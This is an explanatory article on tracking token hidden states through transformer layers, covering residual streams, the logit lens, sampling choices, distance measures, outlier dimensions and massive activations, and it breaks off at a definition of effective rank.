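# Tracking tokens through transformer layers: how trajectory analysis is done and what it can show

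## What a token's path through the layers is

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. For each token (a piece of the text), it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), which every layer changes. Trajectory analysis records these vectors after each layer, groups those that are close together, and follows the groups from layer to layer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, hope the vectors' movement will show how a model gets from a text to a prediction. Whether it can depends on what the vectors contain and what "close" means.

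### Tokens, layers and the update rule

A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. A table in the model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The embedding for "bank" is the same wherever the word occurs, although some models add another vector for its position in the text. The token's vector has the same number of coordinates from the first layer to the last. GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model from OpenAI, has 12 layers and uses vectors with 768 coordinates.

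A layer has two parts. Attention combines, at each position in the text, material from the vectors at that position and at others. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector: as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains, residual connections add the output of each part to what was there before. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the rule in one line:

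$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for position $i$ after layer $l$; $a_i^l$ is the attention output and $f_i^l$ is the feed-forward output. The layer adds its update, the sum of these two outputs, to the old state to get the new one. The formula omits layer normalization, a rescaling that most current models apply to the inputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. The rescaling changes the two outputs, but the layer still adds them to the old state.

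Suppose a model has two layers and represents a token's state with two coordinates. A token starts at the embedding (1.0, 0.0). In layer 1, attention adds (0.2, 0.5) and the feed-forward block adds (−0.1, 0.3), so the update is (0.1, 0.8) and the new state is (1.1, 0.8). If the update in layer 2 is (−0.6, 0.5), the token ends at (0.5, 1.3). The final state is the embedding plus every update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream, and notes that whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless another layer adds its negative.

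### Why the path is not the history of one word

The hidden state at "bank" can contain information about other tokens as well as "bank" itself, because of attention. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel within a layer. At each position, it computes a vector from the state at every position it can draw on, takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the state at the current position. Without attention, a model could predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues therefore describe attention as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. They also believe, but do not present as a measured result, that residual streams often have some directions dedicated to information about other tokens.

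So a token's path depends on its context, and two unrelated words may move closer together simply because both positions have taken in information from the same earlier word. In models that generate text, a position can attend to earlier positions but not later ones, so its context is only the text to its left. The state at "bank" can contain information about the river in "the river bank", but not at any layer in "the bank of the river".

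The second complication is that the model is trained to predict the *next* token. At the last layer, it normalizes the hidden state at each position, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry (the unembedding matrix), and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. So the vector that starts out representing "chord" has to end up encoding a prediction of the token that follows "chord".

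One can watch the change by applying the final readout to the states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) found that in GPT-2 the right next token tends to appear around the middle layers, and later layers raise its probability. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) decoded the hidden states of Google's Gemma-2-2B at every layer for 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text. They counted how often the input token and the token after it were each among the five best matches. The states matched the input token in the early layers and the following token in the late ones, and the two rates crossed at around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B made a similar transition, each at its own depth.

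An example from their data shows how uneven this is. In an article on the Fourier transform, the state at "chord" decodes to "chord" up to layer 9, to "chords" at layer 10, to "itself" from layer 11 to 17, and from layer 18 on to "into", which is the next word. The state at "musical", one position earlier, still decodes to "musical" at layer 20 and only then changes to "instrument", a reasonable guess, though the next word is "chord". Elsewhere, the middle layers decode to meaningless tokens such as "lenker" and "ReusableCell". This doesn't mean the states are empty, because the lens can only return vocabulary entries.

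Two tokens may therefore be grouped together at layer 24 because the same word is likely to follow both, even if the tokens themselves have little in common.

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) point out that each hidden state both contributes to the prediction at its own position and supplies information that attention uses at later positions. Training adjusts the state for both jobs at once, since the error at position 10 also depends on the states at positions 1 to 9. They built models with a separate position for each job by placing an extra "predict" token after every input token. These models had a lower prediction error on unseen text at all five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the advantage grew with size. A variant with the same extra computation but no separation achieved only part of the improvement. This is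 good evidence that the two jobs interfere with each other in a standard model. The results don't show which part of a given state does which job, and a distance between two states mixes the two.

### Two things that researchers call a trajectory

A token trajectory is the ordered list of one token's hidden states, from the embedding to the last layer:

$$\tau_i = (h_i^{0}, h_i^{1}, \dots, h_i^{L})$$

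A model with $L$ layers gives $L+1$ vectors per token, because the embedding counts as layer 0. The toy token above has the trajectory (1.0, 0.0), (1.1, 0.8), (0.5, 1.3). In GPT-2 Small, a single token's trajectory is 13 vectors of 768 coordinates, or 9,984 numbers. The trajectory consists only of these separate points, so if a plot shows a smooth curve through them, the plotting software added it.

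The literature uses "trajectory" in more than one sense, which changes what a result is about. If the hidden states are laid out in a grid, with one column for each position in the text and one row for each layer, the token trajectory runs up a column. Many authors also use "trajectory" for the path along a row, which follows the states at successive positions in the same layer. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls the path up the column "vertical" and the path along the row "horizontal". *Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space* (Singh, 2023) had earlier described an "encoding walk" through the layers and a "decoding walk" from one output to the next. The "lines of thought" in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2024) are vertical.

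Each step up the column applies a new set of weights, because each layer in most models has its own. Each step along the row uses the same weights on a text that is one token longer. Jaca and colleagues report that trajectories from nearly identical starting points diverge in sudden jumps, but they follow the newest token during generation, along the row. Their finding therefore doesn't show that one token's states diverge the same way from layer to layer. From here on, "trajectory" alone means the path up the column.

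A third usage is easy to miss because the notation looks the same. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) also collect $L+1$ vectors, but each is an average over all positions in a prompt, so together they trace the path of the prompt rather than of a single token. If one token moves by (1, 0) in some layer while its neighbour moves by (−1, 0), their average doesn't change, and the layer appears to have done nothing.

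### Distance and clusters

To say that trajectories approach each other one needs a distance measure, a rule that gives a number for any two hidden states. Two are in common use. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the points:

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (x_k - y_k)^2}$$

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

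Here $x \cdot y$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Subtracting this value from 1 gives the cosine distance.

Suppose five tokens have these states at some layer: A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3), C = (6, 8), D = (7, 7) and E = (−5, 0).

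| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| B and D | 5.00 | 0.99 |
| C and D | 1.41 | 0.99 |
| A and E | 8.94 | −0.60 |

The nearest neighbour of A is B by Euclidean distance but C by cosine similarity, since C points in the same direction as A and is twice as long.

A cluster is a set of tokens that a stated algorithm, with stated settings, groups together at one layer. A very simple algorithm links any two tokens whose distance is below a threshold and calls every linked set of two or more a cluster. With Euclidean distance and a threshold of 2, it finds two clusters, {A, B} and {C, D}, and E belongs to neither. With cosine distance and a threshold of 0.05, it finds one cluster, {A, B, C, D}, and E is again alone. The states are the same in both cases, so a claim that tokens form a cluster is incomplete without the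 distance measure, the algorithm and the settings. Choosing a distance measure raises further problems in real models.

### Presence, readability and use

Imagine that at layer 6 the states of "bank" after words about money form one cluster, and those after words about rivers form another. Somebody who reports this may be claiming any of the following:

1. Presence: the hidden states have this pattern.
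2. Readability: one can recover a piece of information, here the sense of the word, from the hidden states.
3. Use: the model relies on that information, in the way described, to produce its output.

Much confusion in the field comes from evidence for one of these passing as evidence for another.

The text, the distance measure and the algorithm determine whether the two clusters are present. But their presence may have little to do with language. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a series of experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, ran GPT-2 Large with random weights, and its tokens drew together more tightly than the trained model's. The untrained model had learned nothing, so it could not have been sorting words by meaning.

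The usual test of readability is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. One trains it on some sentences and checks it on others; if it tells money from rivers there, the information is in the states in a form that the classifier can pick up. The logit lens is a readout of the same general type, with the model's own output matrix in place of a trained classifier. What such a readout finds is easy to over-interpret. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which a series of operations changes what is in a box, followed by a question about that box. From the last token's hidden states in CodeLlama-13B, a model for program code, probes could recover how the box ended up. The natural guess is that the layers apply the operations one after another. Further probes for the earlier contents of the box found no such sequence, and the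 paper concludes that the model handles the changes in parallel. (These were linear probes, which detect only what a weighted sum of coordinates can separate, so the negative finding is less secure than the positive one.)

Finding a feature in a token's state does not show that the model uses it. As Rai and colleagues put it, a study of which features a model encodes leaves open how the model extracts them and what it does with them. Under the update rule, each layer's contribution stays in the running sum until something cancels it, so a probe at layer 20 may detect what layer 2 added even if no layer in between has used it. To establish use, a researcher has to intervene, for example by shifting the state of "bank" from the money cluster to the river cluster partway through a run and checking whether the final prediction changes from money words to river words. A prediction that merely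 gets worse would prove little, because many disturbances make predictions worse.

### The procedure

The analyst chooses a set of texts and the tokens to follow in them, runs the model, and saves each token's hidden state at layer 0 and after every layer. (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, record at six points within each layer, which separates the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward block.) The analyst then chooses a distance measure and a clustering algorithm, which are used to label every token at every layer. A token's sequence of labels is its cluster path. By comparing the members of clusters at neighbouring layers, the analyst decides which clusters continue, merge or split. Measures of the trajectory itself, such as how far it travels and how sharply it turns, are computed from the full vectors,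 and two-dimensional plots help to inspect them. The analyst then repeats the computation on controls, such as an untrained model and shuffled data. These steps can show that a pattern is present in the hidden states, and a probe can test whether information can be read from them. If a pattern survives the controls, the analyst may propose that its order across the layers reflects an order of processing steps. That inference has its own problems, and the analyst has to test it by changing hidden states or layers during a run and observing the output.

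## Choosing the tokens and recording their states

A clustering algorithm can only group the states it is given, which depend on which tokens the analyst follows, what text surrounds them, and where in each layer the analyst records their states. Each choice hides some information, and some choices produce patterns that are easy to mistake for properties of the model.

### Words alone and words in sentences

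The simplest sample is a list of words, which the analyst feeds to the model one at a time. Concept Trajectory Analysis, a method for clustering hidden states, uses a list of 1,228 words. The software of Ning and colleagues has a mode that goes through a model's whole vocabulary in this way. Since the text has only one position, attention puts all its weight on the word itself. The word "bank" then has a single trajectory, and the model never uses context to distinguish a river bank from a savings bank.

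A lone word is also in the first position, where models often behave unusually. Ning and colleagues found that in LLaMa-7B, most vocabulary tokens have far longer hidden states in the middle layers when they come first than states at later positions. A lone word's path may therefore look nothing like the same word's path in the middle of a sentence. An analyst can put a beginning-of-text marker in front, which moves the word to the second position but still gives it no real context. A fixed phrase such as "The word is bank" also moves the word out of the first position, but then every state contains information about the phrase.

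With real sentences, it's better to follow several occurrences of each word, because a single occurrence of "bank" can't show whether its path is typical of the word or peculiar to the sentence. It's also better to keep each occurrence as a separate point than to average them. If "bank" lies near (4, 0) in sentences about money and near (−4, 0) in sentences about rivers, the average could be (0, 0), where there may be no occurrence. Setting a maximum number of occurrences per word keeps common words like "the" from filling the sample. Words that the model's vocabulary divides into several tokens also need a rule for which tokens to record. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token can draw on the whole word.

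### Which positions

For *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, the researchers cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, ran between 3,000 and 14,000 of them through GPT-2 Medium, and followed only the last token of each. They chose the last token because the model uses its final state to predict what comes after the chunk. Every trajectory belongs to position 50 and has 49 tokens of context, so neither position nor the amount of context can explain a difference between two trajectories.

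But the chunks end wherever the fiftieth token falls, often in the middle of a phrase, so the sample mixes all sorts of words. It also contains no two tokens from the same chunk, so when tokens merge, an earlier word that they share can't be the cause. The study can therefore show what predictions from different texts have in common, but not how tokens within a text affect each other.

Following every position brings back the differences between positions that following a fixed position removes. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding, and when Ning and colleagues averaged its states over texts and middle layers, successive positions formed a wavy curve. LLaMa has no such added vectors, but its earliest positions still formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones. The researchers could not tell whether this came from the model's way of encoding position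 or from the growing amount of text available to attention. Either way, a word that tends to come early in the sampled passages may end up separated from one that tends to come late. To reduce this effect, an analysis can compare tokens at similar positions and use the first few dozen tokens of each passage only as context, running them through the model but leaving them out of the comparison.

### How many texts, and of what kind

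Ning and colleagues used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMa, all from books published before 1919. Each set has 131,072 positions. GPT-2 Small produces 9,984 numbers per token, so saving them for a set of this size would take about 5 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number. LLaMa-7B produces 33 states of 4,096 coordinates per token, which would take about 71 gigabytes. They reduced LLaMa's states to 512 coordinates before plotting them, but measured their lengths on the full vectors.

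Counting positions overstates the evidence, because tokens in one passage share a subject, an author and much of their context. If 40 occurrences of "transform" come from one article on the Fourier transform, they may cluster tightly because of the article rather than the word. The number of independent texts is a better guide to sample size, and analysts who split the data should split it by text rather than by token.

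Small samples cause a further problem in high-dimensional spaces. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 769 points into *any* two groups, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. If a linear classifier separates the nouns from the verbs among 300 tokens followed through GPT-2 Small, that result alone is not informative, because the classifier could have separated two random halves of the list just as well. It also has to separate nouns from verbs among tokens it was not trained on.

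### Averages over a prompt or over many texts

Averaging the states at all positions in a prompt traces the prompt rather than a single token. Opposite movements cancel in the average, and if it includes the first position, that position's very long state vector may account for much of it.

Averaging over texts also makes layers look more distinct than they are for single tokens. Suppose that on some coordinate the states after layer 5 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and those after layer 6 have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. Most individual tokens could belong to either layer. Averages over 128 independent texts have a standard deviation of only 10/√128, or about 0.9, so the layers are then more than three standard deviations apart. Ning and colleagues use such averages in the plots that show a clear progression from layer to layer. They had good reason to,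 since they wanted to reduce clutter and separate differences between positions from differences between texts, but the plots don't show that a typical token makes the same orderly progression.

### Where in a layer to record

One can record several kinds of vector within a layer. The table shows the six that Ning and colleagues record, calculated for layer 1 of the two-coordinate toy model. The toy model normalizes a vector by dividing it by the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates, a simple version of what real models do.

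| Recording point | Value | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| After the first normalization | (1.41, 0.00) | Input to attention |
| After attention | (0.2, 0.5) | Attention output |
| After adding that output | (1.2, 0.5) | Running sum |
| After the second normalization | (1.31, 0.54) | Input to the feed-forward block |
| After the feed-forward block | (−0.1, 0.3) | Feed-forward output |
| After adding that output | (1.1, 0.8) | Running sum, the hidden state after layer 1 |

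A token trajectory here consists of the last row from every layer, so it leaves out the changes within a layer. Attention raises the first coordinate by 0.2 and the feed-forward block lowers it by 0.1, but the trajectory records only the net increase of 0.1. Including the third row as well shows both changes but nearly doubles the number of states.

Attention and the feed-forward block take the normalized vectors as input, so these vectors are the natural choice for studying what a layer can detect, but they are poor for following a token's path. Normalization removes most differences in length. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13). In real models, each normalization also multiplies the coordinates by its own learned weights, so a token can appear to move between two layers merely because the weights differ. Also, the difference between two normalized states isn't the update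 that the layer added.

Mixing different kinds of states creates clusters that are unrelated to the text. Ning and colleagues found that attention outputs and feed-forward outputs occupy separate regions in the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMa. A clustering algorithm given both could report two clean clusters at every layer that only separate attention outputs from feed-forward outputs.

### The last state that a library returns

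If the software returns the last state with the model's final normalization already applied, the normalization adds a jump to the end of the trajectory. Suppose a token is at (30, 40) after layer 11 and at (33, 44) after layer 12. The true last step has length 5. With the simple normalization from the table, the final state becomes (0.85, 1.13), and the last step appears to have length 48.6. Cosine distance would not show the jump in this example because the direction stays the same, but the learned weights in a real model usually change the direction too.

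Many researchers get their states from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return a list with the embedding output and the output of each layer. The library's *Model outputs* page warns that the last item in this list may differ from the separate output `last_hidden_state`, because some models, which it does not name, normalize or otherwise process the last state when returning it. In *Last layer hidden state*, a post on the company's forum, a user asks whether the last of GPT-2's 13 states comes before or after the final normalization. Another library, vLLM, can also save hidden states, and its *Hidden State Extraction* says that those from the last layer do not have the output normalization applied. Two analysts who use different libraries may thus get different final steps in a token's trajectory from the same model and text.

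An analyst can check whether the last returned state is already normalized with a few lines of code that multiply it by the unembedding matrix and compare the result with the model's own scores. The state is already normalized if the two match, and not if they match only when the final normalization is applied first. Some models also rescale the scores after the multiplication, so the comparison has to account for that. If the state is normalized, the analyst can record the last layer's output directly during the run or leave out the last step.

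An anomaly in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* shows why it is worth checking whether the last recorded state has been normalized. The researchers predicted each token's later states from its earlier ones, using the average rotation and stretching of the whole sample. This worked all the way to the last layer in GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2 7B, but in Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, the error at the last layer was much larger than expected. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may be the cause but leave the question open. A normalized last state would also produce this kind of error. The researchers say that their GPT-2 trajectories exclude the final normalization, but they do not report a check for the other models. However, Llama 2 went through the same procedure without the anomaly, so normalization is only a possible explanation.

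### Two studies of how findings depend on the sample

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether a coordinate that seems to have a meaning in one set of texts keeps it in another. BERT is a Google model from 2018 that reads a sentence in both directions at once. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through it: Quora questions, two collections from Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept the last-layer state of a marker that BERT puts at the start of its input. They picked one of the state's 768 coordinates, listed the ten sentences from one source with the highest values on it, and asked annotators whether these had anything in common. The annotators also saw sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which sets were which.

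On coordinate 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia collections began with a date and reported an event. Those from the novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each list on its own would have suggested a convincing label for the coordinate. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from single coordinates, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. A coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions in the space gave patterns as often as single coordinates did.

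Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the four sources occupy different regions of the space, so the highest values in each come from different places. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source with high accuracy. Second, neighbouring sentences tend to be similar, so the top ten will look alike whichever region they come from. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

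Some directions do have a stable meaning. The researchers also divided the sentences into five groups by their value on a coordinate and checked whether the frequency of a given token rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single source, between 23% and 30% of the coordinate-token pairs had such a trend. Only 1.9% had one in all four sources, which is still far more than chance would produce. A researcher with only one source would therefore find more than ten times as many trends as appear in all four.

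The study examined single coordinates and directions in the last layer, looked only informally at layers 2 and 7, and did not follow tokens' paths through the layers. Its first two explanations still apply to clusters. A researcher who pools novels and encyclopedia articles may find clusters that only separate the two sources, and one who uses a single source may give a cluster a name that doesn't fit other texts.

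Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) come closer to clustering in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, and they test what a simplified description predicts about the model's behaviour. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket still open. An attention head does this by computing a query vector and a key vector at each position; the better a query matches another position's key, the more weight that position gets.

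The researchers collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. First, they kept only the few directions along which the vectors vary most. Separately, they grouped the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that finds a chosen number of cluster centres, and replaced each vector with its nearest centre. Cluster labels in a trajectory analysis simplify the data in the same way, because they treat all members of a cluster as the same. The researchers then ran the model with the simplified vectors and counted how often it made the same prediction as the original.

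When new strings had an arrangement of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training, four directions were enough for the simplified model to agree almost completely with the original. On new arrangements, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions. The k-means version had the same weakness. The simplified vectors captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or an even depth, but lost finer ones that the model needed for unfamiliar strings.

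Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java functions and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time by keeping only the main directions. Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no clear gap. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function, where simplifying a single head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

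How much a better sample can fix this depends on the cause. If the 1,000 strings lacked the unfamiliar cases, more varied text would help, and Friedman and colleagues think it might narrow the gap. But a feature can be important to the model and still account for little of the variation among the vectors, and clustering will tend to miss such a feature however many texts are added.

Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, and the second simplified queries and keys rather than hidden states, so neither shows how large the effect would be for token trajectories in a recent large model. Their methods apply more widely than their percentages, because anyone with a trajectory analysis can repeat it on different text and check which results remain.

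### A stability test

Suppose an analyst finds that nouns separate from grammatical words, such as "because" and "of", at layer 3 of a 12-layer model. The analyst should repeat the analysis in three ways before interpreting this result.

The first is a split-half test. Set some texts aside and divide the others at random into halves A and B. Cluster the tokens of each half separately. Then assign every token in the texts set aside to the nearest cluster from A and, separately, to the nearest cluster from B, and compare the two groupings. A common measure is the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of tokens that both groupings put together and corrects for chance:

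$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(S_A + S_B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{S_A S_B}{N}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the numbers of pairs that groupings A and B each put together, $S$ is the number that both put together, $N$ is the number of all pairs, and $E$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. For example, A might group six tokens as {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and B might group them as {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Of the 15 pairs, A puts 6 together, B puts 7 together, and they share 4. The index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32, which is low given that the two groupings disagree about only one token. Chance agreement is high with so few tokens, so the test needs many more.

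The second repetition uses the same words in a different kind of corpus, such as news reports if the first consisted of novels. The agreement between halves of one corpus shows how much agreement to hope for between the two corpora. If the halves score 0.85 and the two corpora score 0.3, the pattern is probably specific to the first corpus. If even the halves score 0.3, there are too few texts, or the algorithm is dividing a continuous cloud at arbitrary places.

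The third matches word frequency. Grammatical words are on average much more common than nouns, so the two clusters might be common words and rare words. The analyst pairs each noun with a grammatical word of about the same frequency, tracks the same number of occurrences of each, and leaves out words without a partner. This will exclude "the" and "of", because no noun is as common, so the claim will no longer cover them.

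The analyst should write down what counts as agreement before running any of this, since almost any result looks like partial agreement afterwards. For the example, the note might read:

- Split halves: a median index of at least 0.8 over 20 random divisions, with the separation appearing between layers 2 and 4 in at least 18 of them.
- Second corpus: an index of at least 0.6, with the separation between layers 2 and 4.
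- Matched frequency: nouns and grammatical words still fall into different clusters at those layers, with at least 80% of each in its own cluster.

Another analyst could defend different thresholds. A pattern that meets these is unlikely to be due to chance features of the texts, but it may still be an artefact of the distance measure. If a few very large coordinates determine which states count as close, they will do so in both halves and in both corpora.

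## Choosing a distance measure

Cosine and Euclidean distance can give different nearest neighbours for the same token. For the states a = (1, 0), b = (10, 0) and c = (0, 1), the nearest neighbour of a is b by cosine similarity and c by Euclidean distance.

If a and c each gain a third coordinate of 10, their cosine rises from 0 to 100/101, or 0.99, although their first two coordinates differ as much as before. Their Euclidean distance stays at 1.41 because equal coordinates cancel in the subtraction. But Euclidean distance has a similar weakness when the large coordinate varies. If the third coordinate is 10 in a and 14 in c, the distance becomes 4.24, and that coordinate accounts for 16/18 of the squared distance.

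Cosine ignores the length of a token's state, but length affects how far a layer's output turns that state. A reasonable argument for always using cosine is that each layer normalizes its input, which removes most differences in length. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* measures similarity on normalized states for this reason. However, the layer adds its output to the state as it was before normalization. Suppose a is (1, 0) and b is (10, 0). A feed-forward block that receives the same normalized vector for both will add the same output to both, say (0, 1). Then a becomes (1, 1), a turn of 45 degrees, and b becomes (10, 1), a turn of less than 6. Their cosine drops from 1 to 0.77, and an analyst who looks only at cosines would not see that the difference in length caused the drop.

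### Length

Layers keep adding to the residual stream, so states tend to grow longer unless the updates cancel. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the average length of the states for tokens after the first starts to rise about halfway through the models tested, and rises sharply towards the end. In Gemma 7B, however, the states start long, most of them shrink, and they grow again in the late layers.

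This matters when an analyst uses one threshold at every layer. The states (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 1.41 apart, so a threshold of 2 links them. If both double in length by the next layer, they are 2.83 apart, and the same threshold no longer links them. In Gemma 7B, a fixed threshold could make tokens appear to gather in the middle layers and scatter at the end even if their directions never changed. Dividing every state at a layer by that layer's median length avoids this problem and, unlike cosine, preserves the differences in length between tokens.

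### A direction that all states share

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) sampled random pairs of words from different sentences and computed the cosine similarity between their states. The average would be about 0 if the states pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, where any two words therefore look nearly identical by cosine similarity.

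A raw cosine therefore means little without this baseline. If occurrences of "bank" have an average cosine of 0.95 and random pairs average 0.99, the occurrences of "bank" are less alike than unrelated words. Ethayarajh subtracts the random-pair average at each layer and finds that occurrences of the same word become less alike in higher layers.

However, subtracting the baseline shrinks the corrected value as the baseline approaches 1. A word at 0.8 with a baseline of 0.6 gets a corrected value of 0.2, while a word at 0.995 with a baseline of 0.99 gets 0.005, even though both are halfway between the baseline and 1. Part of the reported decline may therefore come from the rising baseline. The near-perfect cosines in the last layer also need care, because Ethayarajh took the models from an early version of Hugging Face's library, which may return the last state with the final normalization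 applied.

### Outlier dimensions

The shared direction turns out to lie mostly along a few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the fact that a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate out of 768 contributed 76% of the average cosine, and the top three contributed 97%. In layer 11 of XLNet, another model, a single coordinate contributed more than 99%. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

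A large coordinate that never varies would raise all cosines, but the other coordinates would still distinguish tokens. So Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether the outliers determine *which* pairs look similar. When they removed the top three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. After they removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the figure was 5%. At the embedding layer of both models, the removal changed almost nothing. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance.

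One could defend the measures if the model itself relied mainly on these coordinates. To test that, Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine changed the predictions very little; in BERT, the mismatch was smaller. (They zeroed each coordinate by way of the normalization's learned weights. A large value therefore still affected how much the normalization shrank the other coordinates, and the test misses any use the model makes of that.)

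All these models date from 2018 and 2019, and the percentages won't carry over to a current one. However, the decomposition takes only a few lines of code, so readers can compute the percentages for the model they are studying.

### The first token and the apparent compression of the middle layers

Some of the largest values occur at the first token of a passage. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. An analyst who pools many passages will therefore find that their first tokens form a tight cluster, whatever the words are.

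Researchers call these extreme values massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they appear abruptly in one layer and keep a stable direction afterwards. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues plot the process for six models. In most of them, the first token's length jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the increase happens in more than one stage. Many attention heads then put most of their weight on this token, a pattern called an attention sink.

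At the same layers, the states of the whole text seem to collapse onto very few directions, which can be measured with their singular values. The first singular value is the square root of the sum of the states' squared projections onto the direction along which they extend most. The second is the same quantity for the direction along which they extend most at right angles to the first, and so on. The squares of all the singular values add up to the sum of the states' squared lengths.

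Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that one long token is enough to produce the collapse. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then the first singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, says how closely the other tokens line up with the first. The proof is short. Along the first token's own direction, the squared projections add up to exactly $M + \alpha R$, and the best direction can't do worse than that one.

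Suppose a text has one token of length 3,000 and 99 tokens of length 10. Then $M$ is 9,000,000 and $R$ is 9,900, so at least 99.89% of the total squared length lies along one direction. This holds even if the other 99 tokens are as spread out as possible, all at right angles to one another.

The experiments agree with the theorem. From layer to layer, changes in the first token's length correlated at −0.9 with changes in the entropy of the squared singular values, a measure of how many directions the states use. When the researchers removed the first feed-forward block's output from only the first token in Llama 3 8B, that token stayed about as long as the others, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

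This is convincing evidence about why entropy falls in the models Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested. They go further and describe the middle layers as a phase in which the model compresses information. Their theorem makes compression harder to infer from the fall in entropy, since entropy would fall whether the other tokens were moving together or apart. Finding out which is happening requires recomputing the entropy without the first token.

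Excluding a token with massive activations from the comparison doesn't remove its influence on the other tokens' states. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that rearranging normalization can suppress massive activations while attention sinks remain, so the sinks don't depend on the large norm of the token's state.

### Effective rank

Effective rank turns the singular values into a count of directions. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares $p_k$, then take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

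$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

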